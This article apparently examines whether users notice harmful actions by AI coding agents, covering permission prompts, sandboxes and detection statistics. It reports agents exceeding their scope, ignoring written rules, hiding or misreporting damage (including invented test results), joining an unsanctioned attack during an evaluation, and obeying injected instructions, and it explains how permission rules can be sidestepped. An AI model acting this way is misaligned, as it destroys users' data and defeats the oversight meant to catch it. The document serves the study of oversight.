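# Whether users notice harmful actions by AI agents, and how human oversight scales with AI capability

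## How AI agents act and where a user can stop them

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands or editing files, whereas a chatbot only explains how to do the task. Most agents that work on a person's computer are programming tools, though people also use them to analyse data, administer machines and operate online accounts. An agent usually works with its user's access rights, so it can do any damage the user could, such as overwriting a document, emptying a folder or publishing a password.

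The usual safeguard is human oversight, in which a person approves the agent's actions before they run or reviews the work afterwards. This protects the user only if the person notices a harmful action, meaning one that causes a loss the user did not ask for and would have refused if they had understood it. Experiments can answer, at least in part, how often people notice harmful actions, why they miss some, and whether they will miss more as models become more capable.

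### One request, step by step

The model inside an agent only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, a program that executes the model's actions and can ask the user first. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor are all harnesses. The harness gives the model a list of tools, and the model uses one by writing a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and its inputs.

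*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) separates these tools into two types. Built-in tools do fixed jobs such as reading, writing and searching files. The harness carries these out itself, so it can identify the file before touching it. The shell tool runs any command that a user could type into a terminal. The harness receives the command only as a line of text and passes it to the operating system.

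Suppose a programmer types "fix the failing tests", the example that Anthropic uses in its guide to Claude Code. The work then goes roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the request to the model, along with descriptions of the tools.
2. The model replies with a tool call: run the test suite.
3. The harness compares the call with the user's settings. It runs the command, refuses it, or shows a permission prompt, which is a request that the user allow or refuse one action before it runs.
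4. The harness returns the output to the model, for instance the error text from two failed tests.
5. The model reads the errors and issues the next call, to search for the relevant source files. More calls follow, to read those files, edit them and run the tests again.
6. The cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the user stops it.

The user's four-word request named no file or command. The model chose each step based on the result of the previous one. Zhong and colleagues note that a session can repeat this cycle hundreds of times. A user who wanted to approve every step in such a session would face hundreds of decisions.

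### Two deletions that look alike

Many of those decisions concern shell commands, which pack a lot of consequence into very little text. Here are two:

`rm -rf build`

`rm -rf ~`

In both commands, `rm` means remove, `-r` extends the removal to everything inside a folder, and `-f` tells the computer not to ask for confirmation. Neither command moves the deleted files to a recycle bin. Programmers routinely run the first command, which clears a folder of compiled output that the computer can regenerate. In the second, the tilde means the user's home folder, so the command deletes the user's documents, photographs and account keys.

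Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one, an agent tried to delete a stray file named "~" but failed to mark the character as a literal name, so the shell interpreted it as the home folder and deleted that instead. A user watching the agent's reasoning would have seen a sensible intention throughout.

A third command, `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`, is harder to judge by reading. It deletes the contents of whichever folder the variable DIR names, but if DIR is empty, it starts deleting from the top of the disk. The command looks the same on screen in both cases, so a user can't tell which will happen without knowing the value of DIR.

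Claude Code has a check for this kind of mistake. It looks for commands that would delete the home folder, the disk's root folder, the current project or a few similar targets, and such a command can't run on a standing permission alone. Anthropic warns in the documentation that the check can miss some commands. It also covers only deletions of this recognisable form, so a person or another program has to judge everything else.

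### Four points at which a person can step in

A user can set limits before the agent starts. Anthropic offers a sandbox for Claude Code, a closed environment in which the user chooses which folders and network addresses the agent can reach. Users can also restrict the agent's access rights. In an example from Anthropic's engineers, an agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete records from it, whatever command it tries. These limits work without the user's attention while the agent runs, which is a major advantage over the methods described below.

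Sandboxes can also interfere with ordinary work, because programs often need files outside them. Zhong and colleagues found sandboxes blocking test suites and project builds. Of the six harnesses they compared, three left the sandbox off until the user turned it on, two had it on by default but offered to rerun failed commands outside it, and one had no sandbox. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it, since an agent that is allowed to edit a project can generally delete it too.

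A written instruction such as "don't push anything to the server" is weaker than a limit. According to Anthropic's documentation on permissions, it influences what the model attempts, but the harness does not enforce it. In a long session, the instruction can also be lost when the harness condenses older parts of the conversation to make room.

The user can next intervene when the agent proposes a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the model reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a proposal, and it normally cannot edit the source code until the user approves. The user can send the proposal back with changes, approve it and inspect each edit, or approve it and leave the individual steps to an automated checker. A single approval covers a lot of work, and more people can judge a plan in ordinary language than a shell command. But a plan only describes what the agent intends to do,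 and the commands it later runs may do something else. For example, "Clear out the old build files" is a reasonable step to approve, but a stray tilde in the command that carries it out could delete the user's home directory.

Approving actions one at a time gives the user a last chance to stop each action before it happens. In Anthropic's example, the prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite") and the exact command (`npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests), then asks whether to proceed. The user can answer yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to the automated checker; or no. A user who refuses can add a comment, which the model receives as the reason before it continues. Without a comment, the agent normally stops until the user types something new. Unlike a plan, the prompt shows the command itself, but it generally doesn't show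 the command's effect, such as which files it will delete.

Last, the user can review the result by reading the changed lines of code, running the program or opening the finished document. The reviewer no longer has to predict the effects, but any damage has already been done. How much that matters depends on whether the user can reverse it. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before the model edits it, so the user can return to an earlier state. These copies can't undo changes to a database, a live website or any other remote system, and Anthropic directs users to rely on permissions for those systems.

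A user can also interrupt at any time by pressing the Escape key, which cancels the running command. This only helps if the user is watching. Because the command has already started by then, an interruption is more like a very early review than an approval.

### Permission settings

The permission settings determine when the harness prompts the user for approval. Four arrangements are common.

The harness can require the user's approval before each action. Claude Code does this in Manual mode, except for commands that only read, such as listing a folder, which run without approval.

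The user can add allow-rules, which approve a whole class of commands in advance. Choosing "don't ask again" at a prompt for `npm test` saves a rule that also covers later sessions in the same project. A rule that allows `git log` followed by anything lets the agent read a project's history, while one that allows `git` followed by anything permits every git operation, including those that discard work. If a rule allows a program that exists only to launch other programs, it allows whatever the agent chooses to launch with it. Rules also match the text of a command rather than its effect. Anthropic gives the example of a rule against `git push` that does not match `git -C . push`, which performs the same operation.

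The user can turn off permission prompts. This is called bypassing permissions in Claude Code, and programmers call it "YOLO mode". Anthropic advises using it only in an isolated environment where the agent cannot damage the host machine.

An automated checker is a program, usually an AI model, that judges an agent's actions or output in place of a person or alongside one. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews risky kinds of action before they run and blocks those it judges dangerous.

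The table gives the outcome in Claude Code, in a terminal, for three actions under each arrangement.

| Setting | Edit an ordinary project file | Run `npm test` | Run `rm -rf ~` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Ask, with an allow-rule for `npm test` | Asks | Runs | Asks |
| Automated checker | Runs unchecked | Runs if the checker allows it | Asks, and refuses after two minutes without an answer |
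| No prompts | Runs | Runs | Asks, and refuses after two minutes, unless the user has disabled this |

How many of an agent's actions a user has to approve depends on the permission mode and the harness. Some modes ask before only some actions. Claude Code's "accept edits" mode lets the model change files and run common file commands within the project without asking. Those commands include `rm`, so `rm -rf build` would run without a prompt. In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked before a built-in tool wrote to a project file, while Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor allowed the write without asking.

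In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code as an alternative to having users approve each action. At the time, Claude Code still asked for approval by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The company's engineers were already worried about "approval fatigue". They wrote in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they approve.

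From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cites users' approval of 97% of prompts as one reason for the change. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan unless someone has chosen otherwise. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

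A typical Claude Code user therefore now sees a permission prompt only for the critical deletions described above, for actions the user has marked as always needing approval, and when the checker has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when the work touches important production systems. Evidence about how well people answer prompts remains relevant to those cases, to everyone who stays in Manual mode, and to other harnesses that use permission prompts. It also provides the baseline for judging any replacement for the human approver.

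### Where the question comes from

Concerns about how well people supervise machines long predate AI agents. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) describes industrial plants and aircraft where designers automated a job because they thought the human operator unreliable, then left the same operator to monitor the automation. People are poor at watching for very rare events. Bainbridge also identified a problem that better vigilance would not fix. If a computer makes decisions because human judgement is not good enough, the human monitor has no sound basis for deciding which of them to accept. This is an early outline of the argument that oversight weakens as the overseen system improves.

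Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues introduced the term "scalable oversight" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), using the example of a robot that cleans an office. A person could judge the robot's work by inspecting the office for hours, but nobody has time to do that for every training example. The trainer instead relies on quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can pass those by hiding the dirt. Researchers have since extended the term to harder cases, in which the overseer might be unable to judge the work even with enough time. Scalable oversight now means methods intended to let weaker overseers, human or AI, supervise more capable AI systems.

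*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, interpret and override its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on how it is used, so one that filters job applications does, but a coding agent on a programmer's laptop usually does not.

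Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, postponed it without changing its wording. The requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

The article is most concrete about remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. Elsewhere it requires providers to enable people to notice problems, but it sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

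## Harmful actions, and how much of the harm a user can see

An action counts as harmful only if the user would have refused the loss it causes, so wiping an old disk on the user's orders is harmless. When Anthropic reviewed Claude Code sessions in 2026, it had a model grade actions on two separate scales, one for severity and one for how explicitly the user had requested the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

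It is often hard to know what a user would have refused. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants a script that appends one file to another, renumbers the lines and works even if run twice. The agent's script empties the source file after copying it, so that a second run adds nothing. The merged file is correct, but the user never asked the agent to change the source file. Chen and colleagues count this as harm. Some users wouldn't mind, while others might discover later that another program needed the file.

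*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which covers only coordinated, goal-directed action towards a harmful outcome and excludes general mistakes. That suits a study of models' goals, but a person deciding whether to approve a command also has to catch mistakes, because a stray tilde in a delete command can erase the same files as a deliberate deletion.

### Where the harm comes from

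Zhong and colleagues found the model at least partly at fault in 168 of the 290 public reports they studied. The table shows the causes they identified, and a report can have more than one.

| Source of the harm | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken goal | 76 | While reorganising folders, an agent deleted years of teaching materials that it should have archived |
| Exceeded scope | 50 | Asked to delete only the files it had created, an agent deleted all of the project's code |
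| Misused tool | 27 | Badly formed quotation marks caused a command to wipe an entire drive |
| Ignored instruction | 38 | An agent discarded three days of saved work despite a written rule against that command |
| Forgotten instruction | 28 | After the harness condensed a long conversation, an agent rewrote a project's history without permission |
| Instructions from an outsider | 21 | Text planted on a web page led an agent to send passwords to an attacker |

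Some of the responsibility lies with the person instructing the agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) distinguishes the agent's failures from those of the person who sets it up, such as giving it an instruction as broad as "resolve all complaints". Often both contribute. In a case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only their local copies.

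Researchers assigned these causes based on written reports, which can be wrong about why something happened. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanations by rebuilding 96 incidents offline. Nearly every rebuild had a control version that lacked only the hazard blamed in the report. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it, so the hazards that people blame do seem to cause this kind of harm. In 51 of the 108 rebuilds, none of the five models caused any harm during the main runs, so some of the reported mistakes may be ones that current models no longer make.

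Injected instructions (prompt injection) are far more common in demonstrations than in reported incidents. Wang and colleagues catalogued 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, and 76 of them were prompt injections. Of the 72 incidents in the catalogue that caused real-world harm, only 2 were prompt injections, and 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent was doing its assigned task and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. The count of harmful prompt injections may be too low, since the victim of a successful theft might never find out.

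Neither catalogue has a category for a model that sets out to do harm. Anthropic lists this as a fourth reason for dangerous actions, after overeagerness, honest mistakes and prompt injection, but wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing it in practice. The closest documented case came that July. According to Wang and colleagues, about 700 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and no human attacker directed them. The agents were working on their evaluation tasks, so the attack looks more like a way to complete them than an attempt to do damage. Field reports are a poor way to find deliberate harm, because deleting files has the same result whether the agent does it deliberately or carelessly.

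### What a user would need in order to see it

Harm from any of these sources can be obvious or well hidden. One way to grade its subtlety is to ask what is the least a user would need in order to see it:

- the text of the command alone
- the text, plus knowledge of the project
- the effects, after the command has run
- something that the user is never shown

One of the 290 reports involves a Mac user whose agent deleted their home folder while cleaning up an old project. Campfyre's *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, a repost of the user's account, preserves the command:

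`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three items are folders in the project, and the last is the home folder. Anyone who reads the text and knows what the tilde means can see the harm. But in another of the reports, an agent repeatedly deleted configuration files with `rm -rf`, and the user approved every deletion without reading the prompts.

Other commands look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the project. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a software business community, although the user had ordered a freeze on changes. In Wang and colleagues' reconstruction, the agent has to repair a broken search function, and the natural way to check the repair is to run `make test`. The project's documentation mentions that the tests share a database with the live site. The tests begin by recreating a table in that database, which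 wipes 1,206 live records. Programmers run `make test` routinely, so only someone who remembered the shared database would have a reason to refuse.

Sometimes the user would also have to trace the code to foresee the harm. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked for a script to clear out temporary files that agents leave behind. The model tested whether the script would block deletion of the home folder, and it did. But the test's own cleanup step reused the variable that held the home folder's location and deleted the folder. Guillemot would have had to follow that variable from the test into the cleanup step to foresee the deletion. He recovered most of the data from other copies.

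Zhong and colleagues built eleven tasks in which a routine command does hidden damage, and varied how hard the harmful code is to find. Where it is easiest to find, it is in a short, readable script. In harder tasks, the command starts a script that starts another, sometimes through three or more levels. In the last three, the command runs a compiled program supplied without its source code, such as a "lint" tool that is supposedly a style checker but deletes source files. A user can't realistically read a compiled program, so the missing files would be the first sign of trouble.

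Although each project had at most 41 lines of code, Claude Code and Copilot each let the damage happen in ten of the eleven tasks. Gemini let it happen in nine and failed to run the command in the other two. Codex asked the user for approval each time, but its prompt showed the command without the hidden effect. Zhong and colleagues did not count this as a success, because nothing in such a prompt would lead a user to refuse.

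Users can miss even visible effects if they don't look in the right place. In the example from Chen and colleagues, a user who opens the merged file will find it correct and may never open the file that the agent emptied. Zhong and colleagues note that users can also miss deleted code when the deletion makes an error message go away, because the program then appears to be fixed.

A user may find no sign that an agent has stolen passwords. When the agent reads a password file and sends the contents to an outsider, no file changes and the project works as before. Unless the harness reports the transfer, the user can review everything on the screen and still miss it.

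The grade depends on the action, what the user knows, and what the harness displays. The "lint" example would be easy to catch if the prompt listed the files the command would delete, and Zhong and colleagues have built a file system that records such effects. A low detection rate in a study can therefore mean that people overlooked visible harm, or that the prompt gave them no way to see it.

### What the 290 reports record

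Zhong and colleagues collected reports published between February 2024 and March 2026. Most (205) came from GitHub, where programmers share code and file bug reports. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (11). The reports covered 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

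They then divided the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which someone had demonstrated an attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. To label the reports, the researchers worked through 100 by hand and defined the categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers checked its labels and refined the definitions. The figures below cover the 207 incidents and exploits, and each percentage excludes reports that lack the relevant information.

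Overwriting or otherwise corrupting files was the most common kind of harm (44%), followed by deletion (39%) and leaked secrets (17%). In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project, to system files, personal files or secrets. A reviewer who looks only at the project's code changes would miss that damage.

An agent's own summary is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, because agents usually did not acknowledge the harm they caused. In 68% of cases the agent carried on without mentioning it, and in 21% it recognised the harm and apologised. In the remaining 11% it made false statements, such as reporting invented test results or claiming to have fixed bugs that were still there.

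By contrast, 83% of users in the reports noticed the harmful action at once, 10% noticed later and 8% never did (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding). But many of them noticed too late to undo the harm. The loss was permanent in 40% of cases, with 23% losing everything affected and 17% losing part of it. Users could recover only with substantial effort in 29% of cases, and easily in 31%.

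The 83% describes people who noticed harm that had already happened, so it is not a detection rate for permission prompts. Many of them never had a chance to refuse. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision.

### Why public reports overcount harm that people noticed

A user has to notice harm before reporting it, so public reports leave out most unnoticed harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents take 1,000 harmful actions, and that users notice 500 at once, 100 later and 400 never. If one in ten noticed cases leads to a public report, there will be 60 reports, and 50 of them (83%) will be about harm that the user noticed at once. Zhong and colleagues found the same percentage, but the users in this example noticed only half of the harm at once.

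People presumably report harm they notice at a much higher rate than anyone reports unnoticed harm, so a high share of noticed harm in the reports is compatible with almost any true share. The 8% of users who never noticed can't be used to estimate the true share either. Those cases come from security researchers, typically ones showing that an agent could leak passwords silently, so their number depends on what researchers choose to investigate and publish.

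Reports probably also exaggerate how severe the typical harm is, because people are more likely to write about a wiped drive than a small annoyance. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a less selective source: 20,574 coding sessions that developers had logged and made public. A model searched them for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 90.5% of the 16,118 episodes it found, the only harm was extra effort or lost trust. Another 1,372 episodes damaged the code or something else on the system, and 11 of those (0.8%) were hard to reverse, compared with the 40% permanent loss in the public reports. The model's severity labels matched the experts' in only 64% of a test sample, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain all of a fiftyfold gap.

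The session logs are less biased toward dramatic incidents, but they too miss harm that the developer didn't notice, because an episode counted only if the developer visibly objected. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the logs also miss problems that developers quietly fixed themselves.

Automatic tests can find harm that no person has noticed. Chen and colleagues built 150 programming tasks, each with one test for whether the agent did the job and another for a specific kind of damage. Four leading agents completed about 95% of the tasks on average, but in 58% of all cases they completed the task and also caused the damage. The 58% figure doesn't measure how common such harm is in ordinary work, because Chen and colleagues searched for tasks that had already led other models to cause damage. It does show that an agent can produce a correct result while causing serious harm elsewhere,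 which a user who checks only the result would never report.

### The cleanup that deleted 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of their live files in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, so the remaining sources are press accounts and an archived copy. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports the story as an allegation. Some caution is reasonable because Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 incident records they checked, usually a number, a date or a model's name. But the technical explanation is plausible and detailed enough that we can ask when a careful user could have known about the deletion.

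According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, a developer asked an AI agent to make eleven repairs to software that analysed historical stock-options data. The agent was to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went smoothly. The eleventh required a fresh "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

The old mirror held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to other folders. These junctions led to the live files. A developer who had this in mind would have known that deleting the mirror was risky, but so far the agent had only been asked to rebuild it.

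The project's own script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent changed its plan and wrote a new script to clear out the old mirror. This was the first point at which a careful user had reason to be suspicious, because the job had been to copy files and now involved deleting them.

Reading the new script might not have helped, because it included a safeguard. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains that the script was supposed to avoid following symbolic links, another kind of pointer to a file or folder. Windows junctions are not symbolic links, so the script followed them and deleted the files they led to. TechRadar says instead that the safeguard covered the junctions themselves but not the folders nested below them. On either account, a reader would have seen a check for linked folders and could easily have been reassured by it. To predict the harm, they needed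 to know both that the mirror contained junctions and that this check would not stop the script from deleting files through them. Someone who knew the project could in principle have seen the harm, but few users would have put those facts together at a permission prompt.

The number of files would have been a much simpler clue. The script removed 55,550 files, more than seven times the 7,332 that the mirror held. Listing the files before deleting them could have exposed the discrepancy. Once the script was running, a user had very little time, because at an even pace it would have passed 7,332 deletions after about 14 seconds. Someone who knew the right number and was watching a running total could have stopped it with most of the live files intact.

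The developer apparently learned of the loss from the agent, which wrote, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something." By then the script had also deleted the contents and history in the project's Git repository, which programmers use to return to earlier versions. Git still had a list of 7,221 file paths but could no longer restore the files. In the archived post, the developer admitted not having properly used GitHub, where a copy might have survived.

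## Measuring detection: hits, false alarms and rare events

Public reports leave out most unnoticed harm, so researchers who want to count misses need a planted-harm trial, in which they put a known harmful item into otherwise ordinary work and record whether people catch it.

Suppose a person answers a series of permission prompts, a few of them for harmful actions. There are four possible outcomes:

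| | Person refuses | Person approves |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless action | False alarm | Correct approval |

The detection rate, H, is the share of harmful actions that the person refuses, and the miss rate is 1 − H. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless actions that the person refuses. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that a trial has to record both H and F, because otherwise someone who refused everything would appear to have perfect detection.

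### Separating ability from reluctance

Two people who are equally good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones can still have different detection rates, because one refuses more readily. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates this ability from readiness to refuse. It assumes that each action gives the person some impression of danger. Harmful actions give a stronger impression on average, but some safe commands look more alarming than some dangerous ones. The person refuses when the impression crosses a threshold.

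Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impressions that harmful and harmless actions give. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, or how much suspicion the person needs before refusing. Researchers calculate both from H and F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1.

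If d′ is 0, the person refuses harmful and harmless actions equally often, so a refusal is no evidence that the action is harmful. If c is 0, the person's miss rate equals their false-alarm rate. The person leans towards approving if c is positive and towards refusing if c is negative.

A hypothetical user refuses 66% of harmful actions and 20% of harmless ones. Since z(0.66) is 0.41 and z(0.20) is −0.84, d′ is about 1.25 and c is about 0.21. The user then gets tired of interrupting useful work and starts refusing only 2% of harmless actions. If their ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones hasn't changed, d′ is still 1.25. Since z(0.02) is −2.05, z(H) is now 1.25 − 2.05 = −0.80, which gives a detection rate of about 21%. The criterion c has risen to about 1.43, and the user misses 79% of harmful actions instead of 34%. To keep catching 66% while refusing only 2% of harmless actions,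 they would need a d′ of about 2.47, roughly twice what they have.

People can also catch more errors by accepting more false alarms. Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff must find errors after its automated checker fails. In one of their examples, the staff catch 50% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and with the same skill they catch 79% at a rate of 20%.

These formulas assume that impressions of danger are equally spread out for harmful and harmless actions. That could easily be false for shell commands, because harmful ones range from an obvious `rm -rf ~` to a compiled program whose effects the user can't see from the command. Researchers can test the assumption by measuring H and F at several levels of strictness and plotting z(H) against z(F), which should give a line with a slope of 1. If it doesn't, Gan and Gan recommend a version of the index that allows for unequal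 spreads.

### Why a high approval rate says nothing about misses

If the invented user sees 10,000 prompts, 10 of them for harmful actions, the prevalence (the share of all actions that are harmful) is 0.1%.

| | Before the user became reluctant | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught, out of 10 | About 7 | About 2 |
| Harmful actions let through | About 3 | About 8 |
| Harmless actions refused, out of 9,990 | About 2,000 | About 200 |
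| Share of refusals that were correct | 0.3% | 1% |
| Approval rate | 80% | 98% |

In both columns, nearly all the refusals are mistakes. Even the reluctant user refuses about 200 harmless actions to stop 2 harmful ones. A user in this position would rarely see a refusal prevent harm, and might reasonably start to approve more actions.

The approval rate barely depends on whether the user catches the ten harmful actions. A user who approves 9,800 of the 10,000 prompts has an approval rate of 98%, whether the 200 refusals include all ten harmful actions or none of them. When harm is this rare, the approval rate is almost exactly one minus the false-alarm rate. A perfect checker would approve 99.9% of these prompts.

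The same applies to the 97% approval rate that Anthropic cited when it changed Claude Code's default. If no more than 3% of the prompts were for harmful actions, users could have caught all of them or none at that rate. The figure is good evidence that most prompts interrupted people unnecessarily, but the number of harmful actions they approved has to be measured separately.

### The low-prevalence effect

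Rarity can itself make people more reluctant to report a target. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) raised this as a concern for people who look for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms. In that paper's experiment, observers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007).

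Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with twenty young adults, who looked for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. They could search each image for as long as they liked and were told on screen whether tools would be common or rare. Half could also press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Images containing a tool | Misses, no correction key | False alarms, no correction key | Misses, after corrections |
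|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

With the uncorrected rates, the formulas give a d′ of about 3.7 in every row, while c rises from about 0.6 to 1.4. This calculation is rough because it uses group averages and only a handful of false alarms, but it matches the wider literature. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in criterion and no reliable change in sensitivity. Radiologists and airport security officers did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift in criterion is probably smaller than the published average, because small studies tended to have the most extreme results.

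The effect also seems to occur in real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months, which raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The fourteen radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the fifteen cancers missed in the clinic.

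The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. The hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the radiologists may also have been less sensitive in the clinic, though 50 cases of each kind are too few to tell. The settings differed in more than prevalence, but Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, since the radiologists had more reason to be careful when they believed the patients were real.

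Harmful agent actions may be rarer than the targets in most of these experiments, which typically appeared in 2% to 5% of images. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used data from a luggage-screening game to study much rarer targets. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare items were different objects from the common ones, so players may have missed some of them because they were harder to recognise.

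### Slips, feedback and wandering minds

It's less clear why people miss rare targets. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, many of the misses were slips, in which volunteers saw the tool but had already pressed the key they pressed almost every time. The formulas can't distinguish a slip from a deliberate reluctance to report a target, because both result in fewer reports. The same could happen at a permission prompt, where a user who nearly always answers yes may do so a moment before taking in the command.

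However, slowing people down doesn't reliably reduce the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews several failed remedies, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the image they hadn't looked at.

Feedback also changes the effect, and can reverse it in some tasks. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, asked people whether coloured dots were blue, then cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Participants who were told after each answer whether they were right began to call fewer ambiguous dots blue, while those who got no feedback called more of them blue. In visual search, Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every answer enlarged the shift towards missing targets,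 and in several recent experiments the shift disappeared without feedback.

It isn't obvious which of these conditions is closer to a permission prompt. Nobody tells users whether they answered correctly, but the work continues after almost every approval, which can feel like confirmation even if the approved action leaked a password without any visible sign.

Another explanation is that people stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, and after a quarter of the searches asked whether they had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the statistical comparisons mind wandering largely accounted for the low-prevalence effect. But Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably has some direct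 effect too. Mind wandering also made people less accurate on displays without a target, which looks more like a loss of sensitivity than a stricter criterion. If this explanation is right, giving users fewer prompts, so that they get less bored, would help more than asking them to be more suspicious.

All these experiments used pictures, which people often judged within seconds, and reading a shell command is a different kind of task. The low-prevalence effect is a good reason to expect that people will miss a larger share of harmful actions when such actions are rare, but we can't infer from it how much larger.

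### Catching, noticing and explaining

A detection rate also depends on what the researchers count as detection. Suppose an agent asks to run a script that will delete the wrong folder. A user could refuse because they see which folder it will delete, approve it and notice the missing files a minute later, or refuse because the script is long and they're in a hurry. Only the user who understood the script has both prevented the loss and shown that they could prevent a similar one.

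The strictest test of timing is whether the user catches an action before it runs. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, volunteers with a correction key missed 27% of the rarest tools on their first answer, but only 10% after corrections. The miss rate in a study of permission prompts could therefore be high or low for the same people, depending on whether corrections count. A correction is useful if the user can still undo the action, but it hardly helps if the agent has just sent a password to a stranger.

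*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes real-time oversight, which can stop a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people study a system's behaviour over time to correct it. A user who notices a loss only after the files are gone can still contribute to systemic oversight, for example by changing a permission rule.

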